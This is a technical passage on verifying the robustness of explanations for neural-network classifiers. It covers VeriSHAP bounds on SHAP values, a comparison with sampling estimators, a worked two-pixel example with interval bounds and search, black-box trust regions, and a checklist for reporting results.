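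### Verified bounds on SHAP values

Verification can also measure how accurately a program has computed an explanation. SHAP is a natural case, because its exact values require every possible set of features. For feature $i$ out of $n$, the value is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $v(S)$ is the network's output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take background values, averaged over the background examples if there are several.

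VeriSHAP, the method by Boetius and colleagues, divides the sets $S$ into groups. Each group includes certain features, excludes others and leaves the rest open. The method represents each open feature by a number between 0 and 1 (original value), and uses linear relaxation to bound the contribution of feature $i$ across the whole group. It multiplies these bounds by the total weight of the group and adds up the results. A group with $a$ included and $b$ excluded features has weight

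$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}} .$$

If the bounds are too far apart, the method splits a group by including an open feature in one half and excluding it from the other.

In the two-pixel network with a black background, the first pixel contributes 1.0 when the second is hidden and 0.8 when it is visible. Before any split, VeriSHAP's bounds on the first pixel's value are 0.8 and 1.0. Splitting on the second pixel separates these two cases, and since each has weight one half, their average gives the exact value, 0.9.

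The upper and lower bounds for a group become equal as soon as the contribution is constant within it, even if many features are still open. A linear contribution is not enough, although the paper says at one point that it is. In this example, the contribution is linear before the split and the bounds still differ. For a linear network, every contribution is constant, so the first bounds are exact.

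Boetius and colleagues applied VeriSHAP to an MNIST image divided into an 8 by 8 grid, which allows $2^{64}$ sets of squares. The bounds showed a recognisable pattern after 25 seconds and met after 34 seconds. The run took 512 rounds of up to 4,096 splits each, about the number needed to try every combination of 21 squares. The black background probably made this easier, because hiding a square that is already black changes nothing. Photographs have few completely black squares, so VeriSHAP may be slower on them.

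### Comparison with SHAP estimators

Most programs estimate SHAP values from a sample of feature sets. Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with four such estimators on small networks for tabular data, not images. They increased each estimator's sample size until it filled the graphics processor's 48 GB of memory, and repeated each estimate 100 times. Dividing the total times by 100 gives the time for one estimate at the largest sample size:

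| Dataset (features) | VeriSHAP, exact | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | LinearMSR | TreeMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (22) | 25 s | 3.5 s | 2.9 s | 2.7 s | 9.0 s |
| Default (23) | 133 s | 1.2 s | 3.2 s | 2.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Auto (25) | 316 s | 3.5 s | 3.1 s | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |

A single estimate was always faster than VeriSHAP, but no estimator matched VeriSHAP's accuracy within the available memory. An estimate also comes without a verified error. Boetius and colleagues point out that repeating an estimate 100 times to see how much the results vary often takes longer than the exact calculation. Ten repetitions could give a rough idea of the variation, and would be faster than VeriSHAP on Default and Auto, but not on Mushroom, where they would take between 27 and 90 seconds. Even 100 repetitions would not reveal an error that all the estimates share.

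Exact values also let Boetius and colleagues rank the estimators on larger problems than before. LeverageSHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP, the most widely used of the four. TreeMSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets, which had not been obvious from earlier tests on tree-based models.

The number of features is only a rough guide to how long VeriSHAP takes. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, it needed 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output. On three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features, it could not compute tight bounds within ten minutes. For up to 20 features, trying every set of features was faster.

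These bounds limit the error in computing the SHAP values of one fixed image, but not how much an adversary could change those values by altering the image. In the two-pixel network, for example, altering the image can raise the first pixel's exact SHAP value from 0.9 to 1.4.

Bounds at two images can still make a measured change more reliable. Suppose VeriSHAP bounds the first pixel's SHAP value between 0.85 and 0.95 at the original image and between 1.35 and 1.45 at the perturbed one. The value must then have changed by between 0.4 and 0.6. This proves, without sampling error, that the worst-case change over the whole ball is at least 0.4. The upper limit of 0.6 applies only to this pair of images. To find an upper bound for the whole ball, the verifier would have to vary the image's pixel values as well as the set of visible features.

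## Choosing a method and reporting the result

The choice of method depends first on the claim to be made, then on the tester's access to the network. A single perturbed image can show that an explanation is fragile, but ruling out a large change requires a proof or a probabilistic certificate. Verifiers need the network's weights, while many sampling methods need only class scores or the finished explanation maps for any image the tester chooses.

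| Claim needed | Access | Network | Explanation | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map can change a lot | Weights | Any size | Gradient-based | Gradient search from many starts | Thousands of maps |
| | Finished maps | Any size | Any | Genetic search | 500,000 maps |
| Random noise rarely changes the map | Finished maps | Any size | Any | Plain sampling, or subset simulation for very rare changes | Thousands to millions of maps |
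| No perturbation in the ball changes the map beyond a limit | Weights | Small | Plain gradient | Interval bounds, then splitting | The work of about 4 maps, plus any splitting |
| | Finished maps | Any size | Any, but smoothed | Randomized smoothing | 100 to 10,000 maps |
| The highlighted pixels fix the prediction | Weights | Small | Set of pixels | One verifier query per pixel | Minutes to hours |
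| The highlighted pixels usually fix the prediction | Class scores | Any size | Set of pixels | Random changes to the other pixels | Hundreds of classifications or more |
| One explanation stays accurate nearby | Class scores | Any size | LIME, SHAP or RISE | Trust region | Up to 100,000 classifications |

No method in the table gives a useful guarantee for the plain gradient map of a large network. Getting one requires a smoothed map or a smaller network.

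### Counting the cost

EVA needs 145 verified bounds for a 12 by 12 grid, because Fel and colleagues compute the bound for the whole ball once and reuse it. Recomputing it for every cell would take 288 bounds. Replacing each bound with $N$ random perturbations takes $145N$ classifications, or 145,000 for $N = 1{,}000$. An interval bound takes about as much computation as two classifications, so sampling takes more computation for any useful $N$.

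The amount of computation needed for smoothed maps depends on the explanation method. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* uses 100 noisy copies of an image, which require 100 gradient computations for a gradient map but 600,000 classifications for RISE.

The genetic search by Huang and colleagues keeps 1,000 candidates in each of 500 rounds, so it needs 500,000 explanations. If each were a RISE map with 6,000 masks, the search would take three billion classifications. At 1,000 classifications per second, one image would take 35 days, compared with ten minutes for smoothing.

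Using fewer masks saves time but makes the map less reliable. *The Query Channel* (2026) studies this trade-off by treating each masked copy as a message that carries a limited amount of information about the network. It finds that the number of superpixels determines how much information an explanation needs, and that fits like those in LIME and SHAP need more queries than the theoretical minimum. A tester who uses fewer masks should therefore compute the map several times on the unchanged image to see how much it varies without any perturbation.

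Interval bounds on a gradient map take little computation by comparison. According to Ghitu and colleagues, they require no more than four forward and backward passes, the same work as computing four gradient maps. On a small network it makes sense to compute this bound first, because no search is needed if the bound is below the threshold.

### A complete measurement

The following network is small enough to check by hand:

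$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 - 2x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, so this is the two-pixel network with an extra unit. Its scores and gradients are the same, but a verifier has to handle all three units.

The original image is $(0.5, 0.2)$, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 0.2, and the other class has a constant score of 0.5. We want the largest $\ell_2$ distance between the gradient at the original image, $(2,0)$, and the gradient at any image in the ball that the classifier gives the same label. We test the claim that this distance is at most 2.

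The label condition needs a separate check. With its standard slopes, CROWN gives a lower bound of exactly 0 on the margin, which is not enough to prove that the label stays the same. α-CROWN raises the bound to 0.0125, so every image in the ball keeps its label and the condition excludes none of them.

To find the lower value, a tester can run a gradient search with softplus in place of ReLU, here with $\beta = 10$, and then test the finished image on the original network. Starting from $(0.5, 0.3)$, the search stalls where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by about 0.17, and the original network's gradient there is still $(2,0)$. Starting from $(0.4, 0.35)$, it reaches $(0.3, 0.4)$, where the gradient is $(1,1)$. The lower value is therefore 1.41, but a tester who tried only the first starting point would have reported zero.

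**A verifier gives the upper value.** The method of Wicker and colleagues bounds the slopes of the second and third units between 0 and 1. Working backwards from these ranges puts the first gradient entry between 0 and 3 and the second between −1 and 2. The corner of this box farthest from $(2,0)$ is $(0,2)$, at a distance of 2.83. No image produces this corner, because it requires the second unit to be off while the third is on, and both switch at $x_1 = x_2$.

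The worst case lies between 1.41 and 2.83, so the claim that it is at most 2 is undecided. The search alone would have disproved a limit of 1. There are four ways to continue.

Splitting the square along $x_1 = x_2$ tightens the bound to 1.41. Both undecided units are on in one half and off in the other, so the gradient is either $(2,0)$ or $(1,1)$. The verifier has to apply the split to both units, since fixing only the second leaves the bound at 2.83. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds gradients when the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs, got its tightest results with intervals or CROWN in the forward pass and intervals in the backward pass. That combination doesn't help here because the forward ranges of the undecided units are already exact.

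*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) automates this kind of splitting. It adds the gradient calculation to the network as extra layers, applies linear relaxation to the extended network, and splits undecided ReLUs. It bounds the length of the gradient, but subtracting the original gradient before computing the bound would give a bound on the change.

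Searching harder is the better choice when the lower value comes from random draws or a few starts. If many different starts end at the same value, more searching is unlikely to help, though their agreement doesn't prove the value is the maximum.

Shrinking the radius can tighten the bound, but the proof then covers only smaller perturbations. At a radius of 0.1, $x_1$ always exceeds $x_2$, no unit is undecided, and the interval bound on the change is zero.

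Changing the model can lower the interval bound. Merging the last two units into one lowers it to 1.41 and leaves every score unchanged. Larger networks usually need retraining, and the training method matters. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) notes that adversarially trained networks resist attacks well but remain hard to certify.

Another option is a network with a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change, a type that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys. If a score can change by at most $L$ times the $\ell_2$ distance between two images, its gradient is never longer than $L$ and never changes by more than $2L$. With $L = 1$, the claimed bound of 2 holds automatically. But a gradient of length 1 changes by 2 when it reverses direction, so this guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is stable.

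Each outcome justifies a different sentence in the report:

| Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 100 random draws find no change | "With 95% confidence, at most 3% of the ball has a different gradient." |
| The search reaches $(0.3, 0.4)$ | "An image within the radius keeps its label, but its gradient differs by 1.41." |
| The interval bound is 2.83 | "The largest change is between 1.41 and 2.83. Whether it exceeds 2 is undecided." |
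| Splitting lowers the bound to 1.41 | "The largest change is 1.41, so it never exceeds 2." |
| The bound is zero at a smaller radius | "The gradient is constant within a radius of 0.1. The claim at 0.2 is undecided." |
| A retrained network passes | "The claim holds for the retrained network, whose accuracy is given alongside. It remains undecided for the original." |

### Trust regions from queries alone

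A company that sells access to a classifier may return class scores but keep the weights secret. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, published at ICML, propose a measurement for this case. They keep one explanation fixed and look for the largest $\ell_\infty$ ball in which it still predicts the classifier's score. If $g$ is the classifier's score and $e$ is the score that the explanation predicts, the fidelity at an image $x$ is

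$$1 - |g(x) - e(x)| ,$$

and it must stay above a threshold, usually 0.75. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a half-width and query up to $Q$ images in the ball.
2. If all of them meet the threshold, accept the ball and try a larger one, querying only the newly added part.
3. If one fails, use its smallest coordinate beyond the last accepted ball as a new upper limit, and try a half-width midway between the two.
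4. After ten rounds, return the largest accepted ball.

With $Q = 10{,}000$, this takes at most 100,000 queries. The simplest strategy draws the images uniformly. The most complex one samples around random centres and repeatedly drops the half of the centres where the explanation does best, so the remaining queries go to those where it does worse.

A trust region doesn't limit how much the map changes. In the two-pixel network, the gradient at the original image predicts a score of $2x_1$. This prediction is never wrong by more than 0.25 within a radius of 0.275, so the trust region at a threshold of 0.75 has that radius. But the gradient can jump from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$ inside this region, just beyond a radius of 0.15. On a dataset of home-equity loan applications, Dhurandhar and colleagues computed LIME explanations at other points. Inside the trust region, these shared an average of 85%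 of their top five features with the original explanation, compared with 77% outside it.

The guarantee for uniform sampling has the form

$$P(\hat f - f^* \le \varepsilon) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-Q\,F(f^*+\varepsilon)} ,$$

where $f^*$ is the lowest fidelity in the ball, $\hat f$ is the lowest one found, and $F(f^*+\varepsilon)$ is the share of the sampled region with fidelity within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest. Nobody knows this share in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the samples, which may have missed the worst region entirely.

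Their tests show that the estimate can be wrong. In one test with ten inputs, the correct half-width was 0.1, but one strategy returned 0.117 on average with $Q = 10{,}000$. At a half-width of 0.117, the lowest fidelity is 0.71, which is below the threshold by more than the allowed error of 0.01, yet the estimated probability of staying within that error was 1.000.

The good results with many inputs may also be partly a coincidence. With 10,000 inputs, uniform sampling returned a half-width of 0.000089, close to the correct 0.0001. But random changes largely cancel in this test, so 10,000 draws would typically find no failure until the ball was about 40 times too wide. The close match probably comes from the third step of the search. If the first ball has a half-width of 1, the smallest of 10,000 random coordinates averages about 0.0001, which happens to equal the correct half-width.

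Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that tests of predictions can't certify explanations. They construct two models that differ only in the weight on a feature that is zero throughout the test data, so the models have identical accuracy and confidence on that data but different gradients. They conclude that certifying against such failures requires access to the model's internals.

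The theorem assumes that the tester sees only outputs on sampled data. A tester who can choose the queries could change the dormant feature and see the score change. But for an unsmoothed explanation, queries can't rule out a change confined to a region that no query reached.

Queries can also test a set of pixels or other features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes Anchors, a method that searches for a set whose values preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability. Anchors estimates that probability by sampling, so its result belongs with the statistical claims in the selection table.

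### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret or repeat a measurement:

- The norm, the radius and the pixel scale, including whether the perturbation comes before or after standardisation.
- The explanation method and its settings, such as the baseline image, the number of masks and the class that the map explains.
- The discrepancy, any rescaling of the maps, and the threshold for calling two maps different.
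- The prediction constraint, and how many perturbed images it excluded.
- The number of samples, starts and search steps, and how the tester chose the original images.
- The confidence level and what it covers. It may apply to one pixel, one image or all of them together. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), it covers new images drawn from the same source as a calibration set. The method limits the probability that an explanation omits a feature whose removal would change the prediction, and gives no guarantee over a perturbation ball.
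- Abstentions, separately from pixels certified as important or unimportant.
- Timeouts, with the verifier, its version and the time limit.
- Whether the upper value is a proof or an estimate, like the limit in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*.
- The object that the certificate covers, which may be the prediction, the plain map, a smoothed map, a set of pixels or one fixed explanation.
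- The classifier's accuracy, especially after retraining.

Publishing the computed ranges also lets other people check a proof. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, uses a small checker for this. The checker confirms that the ranges contain every possible class score in the ball, then compares the lowest score of the predicted class with the highest score of every other class.

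For a set of images, the counts matter as much as the percentages. Suppose a tester examines 100 images, proves that 62 maps stay within the threshold, finds perturbations that break 21, and runs out of time on 17. The share of stable maps among these images is between 62% and 79%. Leaving out the timeouts would give about 75%, but this assumes that the hardest cases are stable at the same rate as the rest.
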